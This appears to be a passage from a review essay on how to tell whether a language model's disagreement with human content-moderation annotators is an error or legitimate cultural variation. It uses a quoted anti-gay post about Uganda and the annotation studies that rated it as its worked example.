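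The evidence that the theory describes people is mixed. Reblitz-Richardson writes that cross-cultural surveys have validated the two groups of foundations. Yu and colleagues cite later research by Mohammad Atari and others, who analysed questionnaires from many societies and found that the relationships between foundations vary considerably from one society to another. In some non-Western samples, fairness does not go with care. A model that places fairness near authority may therefore differ from the Americans who supplied much of the early evidence for the theory, but still resemble people elsewhere. To find out, researchers would need to give people in several countries the same sentences they give the models, and measure how those people relate the sentences to one another.

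Schwartz's values seem to generalise better across cultures. Wu and Piper cite surveys in which people across cultures usually rank benevolence highest and power lowest. In these surveys, cultures differ mainly in how strongly they endorse the less popular values, such as power. GPT-4o and Gemini left these values out of their morals most often, so a model could match the shared ranking while reproducing little of the differences between cultures.

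## When a divergence is an error and when it is legitimate variation

When a model's judgments differ from those of a group of people, calling either wrong requires a standard for the right answer. Writers on annotation and AI ethics disagree about which standard to use and defend at least four: a written policy, the full spread of opinion, the views of the people a harm targets, and basic rights.

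A CREHate post about Uganda reads, "Best wishes Uganda. Fighting back against violent homosexuality & the grooming". In Saakyan and colleagues' analysis, 11 of 15 raters from one cultural quadrant called it harmful, but only one of five from another did. A model that labels the post hateful matches most of the first group's ratings and differs from most of the second's.

### Four standards for the right label

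#### A written policy fixes the label

When a platform has a written policy, the correct label is the one the policy requires, regardless of the annotator's own opinion. Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive guidelines work this way. Users can read the rules in advance, and anyone can cite their wording to challenge a decision. A model that departs from a clear policy has made an error, even if most people agree with the model.

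But whoever chose the policy may have chosen badly, and annotators who apply an unjust rule perfectly will produce unjust labels. The policy's wording may also leave cases open. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* gives the example of a principle that asks for outputs that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who makes that more precise has to decide whose idea of equality to use. Defenders of written policies can reply that writing a rule down exposes this choice to criticism, whereas deciding by majority vote involves a similar choice that goes unrecorded. That is an advantage only if the people affected can get the policy changed.

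#### Disagreement is information to keep

Perspectivists doubt that every item has one right label. In 2015, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty questioned the idea of a single truth behind crowdsourced labels, and Federico Cabitza and others later argued for models that keep several viewpoints, as Xu and Jurgens recount. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that dataset creators usually try to minimise variation, as if a ground truth always existed. In Plank's view, labels also vary because people disagree, the question is subjective or several answers are plausible. On this view, a model that returns one confident label for a divisive post leaves out that variation, whichever label it picks.

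A moderator still has to decide whether the post stays up, and a record of everyone's views is not enough to make that decision. Some of those views come from prejudice or inattention. Xu and Jurgens find a similar gap in research on fairness, most of which describes how models treat different groups without establishing how they should treat them. Perspectivists can answer that keeping a label does not mean endorsing it. Keeping all the labels lets people discount the careless ones later without losing minority labels that could not be recovered from the majority labels alone. This is a good reason to keep the labels, but deciding how to use them requires a further standard.

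Not every task calls for this treatment. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat labelling as measurement and separate an item's difficulty from annotator bias and situational noise. They also propose a diagnostic for whether one shared truth or individual truths fit a task better.

#### The people targeted have greater standing

*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) gives two reasons for putting a targeted group's view first when people disagree about toxicity. First, members of the group may recognise a coded threat that outsiders miss, because people's place in society affects what they are able to know, according to the philosophical theory called standpoint theory. Second, they have more to lose if a harmful post stays up.

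Their model does this through multi-task learning (the "MTL" of the title), which trains one model on several related tasks. It learns one component for each annotator group and one for each target group (the group a post is about), then adds the relevant two. With ten groups of each kind, it needs 20 components instead of 100, which helps because some pairings of annotator and target make up only about 1% of the data. Whoever runs the model can then decide how much each annotator group's predicted judgment counts for each target.

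Members of a group do not all agree, however, and membership does not guarantee insight. In Kim and colleagues' study of disability-related harm, annotators disagreed on over a quarter of the replies. Nor are targeted people always stricter. In Suvarna and colleagues' data, Black raters found posts about Black people less toxic than outsiders did. Gupta and colleagues' approach can accommodate this because it gives raters with greater standing extra weight, not a veto, and one version of their model also captures disagreement within a group. Weighting raters does not determine who the target is, however. For example, a believer may see a post against a church's teaching on homosexuality as an attack on religion, while a gay reader may see it as self-defence.

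#### Basic rights limit which judgments count

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel starts from what John Rawls called reasonable pluralism, in which people hold different but reasonable moral views that evidence and argument alone are unlikely to reconcile. Anyone who built a single moral doctrine into a powerful system would therefore impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel looks instead for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people can accept for different reasons.

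One way to find such principles is to follow the ideas of justice that each society accepts. Gabriel thinks this works only up to a point, because governing a territory shouldn't give someone the right to decide how AI is used there. If a practice is oppressive or endangers human life, developers may need to build in constraints against it even if most of that society supports it. Human rights are a promising source of such constraints. Most people accept that everyone deserves some protection from physical violence, and Gabriel cites justifications for human rights from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

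Gabriel also notes that rights against violence have wide support but leave most questions open, while rights to goods such as health care would give developers more guidance but have less support. Human rights doctrine mainly concerns what states owe individuals, so it is unclear what it requires of an AI system. People can also agree on a principle such as fairness but interpret it very differently, as a review of 84 AI ethics documents cited by Gabriel found. Africa and Central Asia were among the regions underrepresented in that review. Google DeepMind (2020), in a summary of Gabriel's argument, concedes that universal human rights are "not wholly uncontested". But a limit can be useful without answering every question. It can stop a group's approval of violence from counting as evidence that the violence is harmless, even if it doesn't help with ordinary insults.

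### Where the standards part over the Ugandan post

| Standard | What decides the label | Result for the post |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Whether it attacks people for being gay | Probably hateful |
| Perspectivism | How all the raters divided | No single label |
| Standing of the targeted | What gay people think, above all in Uganda | Unknown |
| Basic rights | Whether it supports violating someone's rights | Approval by a group does not make it harmless |

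Lee and colleagues did give the raters a policy of sorts by showing them examples and the UN's definition of hate speech, which covers attacks on people because of their identity. The post fits that definition if it praises Uganda for punishing gay people. But a rater who took "violent homosexuality" literally, as a phrase about sexual violence, could apply the same definition and call the post harmless. Under the policy standard, that rater has either misread the post or found a gap in the definition.

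Someone who gives the targeted group more say would need that group's own ratings, but the published counts of 11 of 15 and one of five do not separate raters by sexual orientation. If about one person in 15 is gay or bisexual, 20 raters would include one or two. Lee and colleagues also recruited nobody in Uganda.

Uganda punishes gay sex with life imprisonment. On the rights standard, no group's approval can make that acceptable. But a moderator has to judge the post rather than the law, and human rights also protect praise for a government's policy as political speech. Someone could consistently hold that the post supports a grave wrong and that a platform should leave it up.

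The votes themselves support only weak conclusions. If 12 "harmful" votes fell at random among 20 raters, a given group of five would receive one or none about 6% of the time. That would be suggestive if the post had been chosen in advance, but Saakyan and colleagues picked it as an illustration from more than 1,500, and some splits this uneven would occur by chance among so many. Under the uniform prior they use, the 95% credible intervals for the true share who find the post harmful overlap, running from 48% to 89% in the first quadrant and from 4% to 64% in the second.

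Five people also cannot represent a type of culture. All five came from Singapore, the only country in the dataset in that quadrant. The Singaporean raters also came from a different recruitment platform and were much younger than, for example, the American raters. Among the Singaporeans, 60% were in their twenties, compared with 3% of the Americans.

The dataset as a whole gives better evidence that countries differ. Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five labels for each post, ignoring country, and compared the groups' majority labels. The groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Singapore and South Africa agreed on only 74%, far below what random grouping would produce. But the average pair of countries agreed on 78.8%, which means they disagreed on about 21% of posts, compared with 19% for the random groups. Most of the disagreement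 between national labels therefore also appears between groups drawn without regard to country.

### Carelessness, unclear policies and different values

Whether a dissenting vote should count as legitimate depends partly on why the annotator cast it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* distinguishes operational failures, where annotators misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, from ambiguity in the policy and from differences in values. Training and quality checks help with operational failures, and clearer wording helps with ambiguity, but differences in values require deliberation about whose views to follow.

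The researchers, from Apple and Harvard, infer each annotator's rules from the labels alone, because people often give unreliable accounts of their own reasons. The method has three steps:

1. A language model marks which safety-related concepts appear in each conversation, such as a false claim presented as true, or a chatbot changing the subject.
2. A program fits a short set of rules to each annotator's labels, in the form "unsafe if A and B are both present, or if C is".
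3. The researchers compare these rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels, or to another group's.

To check the method, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The fitted rules correctly showed this difference.

They then applied it to 350 conversations from DICES, each rated by the same 123 people. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe when the user was abusive, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. The researchers class this as an operational failure. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy did not clearly cover either case, so the researchers class both as ambiguity.

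One example of different values is a conversation in which a user argued that the Earth is flat. The chatbot answered warmly and then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, raters with a college education, unlike those with less education, objected to what could be read as medical advice to drink tea for a cough.

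The causes can be hard to tell apart. A rater who marks a friendly reply to an abusive user as unsafe may have misread the instructions, or may believe that friendliness encourages abuse. The rule fitted to the rater's ratings would be the same in both cases. The researchers accept that there is no sharp line between ambiguity and values, and that their method can identify who disagrees about what, but not why. Their rules can also only count against a conversation, so they would not capture a rater's tendency to forgive a risky answer because the chatbot adds a warning.

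Lee and colleagues looked for causes more directly. Two of them read 400 posts on which annotators from different countries disagreed, and attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjectivity, such as personal bias on a divisive topic. But they judged from the posts, without explanations from the annotators.

Attention checks catch some careless annotators, but they can also remove people who honestly disagree. Lee and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a check, and two of the four checks were posts that all earlier annotators had labelled the same way. Someone who sincerely disagreed with that label would have failed the check.

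Asking people again would give better evidence than labels collected once. A careless rater's answers tend to change on a second pass. If a clearer rule ends a disagreement, the original wording probably caused it, though some raters may just be complying with a rule they reject. Disagreement that remains after both a second pass and a clearer rule is the most likely to reflect a difference in values.

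### Four tests for a model's divergence

#### Does the model understand the text?

As with the guard models in Arabic and Hindi, the first step is to check the model on posts that people interpret the same way. For the Ugandan post, it would also help to ask the model what "the grooming" accuses gay people of. A correct answer would not be conclusive, because the model may not have used that knowledge when it chose the label.

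Agreement among people is also an imperfect measure of comprehension. On posts where all five of a country's annotators agreed, the 2023 version of GPT-4 matched 95% of the US labels but only 87% of the Singaporean ones. The gap may come from unfamiliar local references or, equally, from a norm that the Singaporean annotators shared and the model did not apply.

#### Is the answer stable under rewording?

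If a label changes with the order of the options or the tone of the question, there may be no settled judgment to explain. Lee and colleagues found that adding a country's name to the prompt changed 6.5% to 8% of GPT-4's answers. These changes look more like a reaction to new wording than cultural adaptation, because asking whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" lowered the match with Singaporean labels from 74.7% to 73.3%, and naming any of the other four countries lowered that match by about as much.

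Stability is no guarantee of correctness. A model that misreads a phrase in the same way every time will pass this test easily.

#### Does any real group share the judgment?

A judgment that no known group shares deserves suspicion, but a match proves less than it seems to. Suppose that a model labels five divisive posts by tossing a coin, and a researcher compares its labels with those of 50 groups. If the groups' labels are independent and evenly split, the probability that at least one group matches on all five posts is

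1 − (31/32)⁵⁰ ≈ 80%

A match between a model's judgments and a group's is stronger evidence of legitimate variation if researchers name the group in advance and confirm the match on new posts. Even then, a match doesn't make a judgment acceptable, because the group may be prejudiced. The absence of a match is also weak evidence of error if nobody asked the people most affected.

#### Does the divergence persist under an agreed definition?

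If the model and the annotators agree once both have the same detailed definition, they had probably been using different definitions. If they still disagree, the model may be applying its default idea of the category, the definition may leave the case open, or the annotators may not be following the definition. The first explanation is plausible because Casanova and colleagues' models still made most of their errors with the correct definition in the prompt.

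Small edits can narrow this down. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* tested its inferred rules this way. GPT-4o altered the features that supposedly made a text unsafe, and the researchers checked whether the annotators, which were also language models, changed their labels. For the Ugandan post, a researcher could delete "& the grooming" or replace "homosexuality" with "crime" and see which edit changes the model's label, though this wouldn't show that the definition is a good one.

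A model that misinterprets a post, or changes its answer with the wording, is wrong under all four standards. Otherwise, the same label can be right for one purpose and wrong for another. Calling the Ugandan post hateful may be a correct application of the UN definition but a wrong prediction of what most Singaporeans think.

### What a system can do with legitimate variation

Researchers use the term pluralistic alignment for attempts to build systems that serve people with different values. Each of the main approaches has a drawback.

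The simplest approach is to present several views. A chatbot asked whether the Ugandan post is hateful can explain why many readers would find it threatening and how others might read it. A filter cannot do this, because it has to leave the post up or take it down. An even-handed summary can also make a fringe view look widely held. Someone who accepts the rights standard would want the chatbot to report some views without treating them as equally acceptable.

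A system can instead adapt to the user or community. If it called the Ugandan post harmful for everyone, it would contradict eight of the 20 raters. If it gave each quadrant the label that most of its raters chose, it would still contradict five. The gain would be smaller on a typical post, because Saakyan and colleagues chose this one for the large differences between quadrants.

The ecological fallacy is treating a fact about a group as a fact about each of its members. Saakyan and colleagues warn that data on cultural differences could encourage this error, and that collecting more details about raters makes them easier to identify. People also belong to several groups at once, and the pattern for a person's age group may contradict the pattern for their education level. Adapting a model to a person's own past ratings avoids stereotyping them, but few people will supply enough ratings.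 It also lets users set the standard for posts that harm someone else. A setting that follows the local majority has a similar problem, because it would apply the majority's label to a gay Singaporean too.

Matching a population's distribution means giving each answer as often as people do. This is useful for simulating a survey, but in content moderation it makes decisions random. If 60% of people call a post harmful and the system removes each copy with 60% probability, it will treat two identical copies differently 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). It will also reproduce people's carelessness and prejudice along with their considered disagreement.

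Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced, lets a chosen jury of simulated annotators decide. The jury's makeup could decide whether the Ugandan post stays up. If three-quarters of the jurors come from the first quadrant, as three-quarters of the 20 raters did, the expected share of "harmful" votes is 60%. If half come from each quadrant, the expected share is about 47%, the average of 73% and 20%, and the post would probably stay up.

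This makes explicit whose views count, but whoever picks the jury has much the same power as someone who writes a policy. A simulated juror from a group with few annotators may also reflect only one or two real people. Google DeepMind's summary points to a fairer way to make such choices, Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. For a jury, this would mean choosing a mix of jurors that people could accept without knowing whether they would be the post's author or a gay Ugandan reading it.

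Even with a fair jury, small groups can still lose every vote. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* suggests adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's, so that a text is flagged if any group would find it unsafe. This protects a group that wants more removed, but it lets the strictest group decide each case. It doesn't help a group that wants less removed, such as speakers of African American English whose harmless posts detectors already flag too often.
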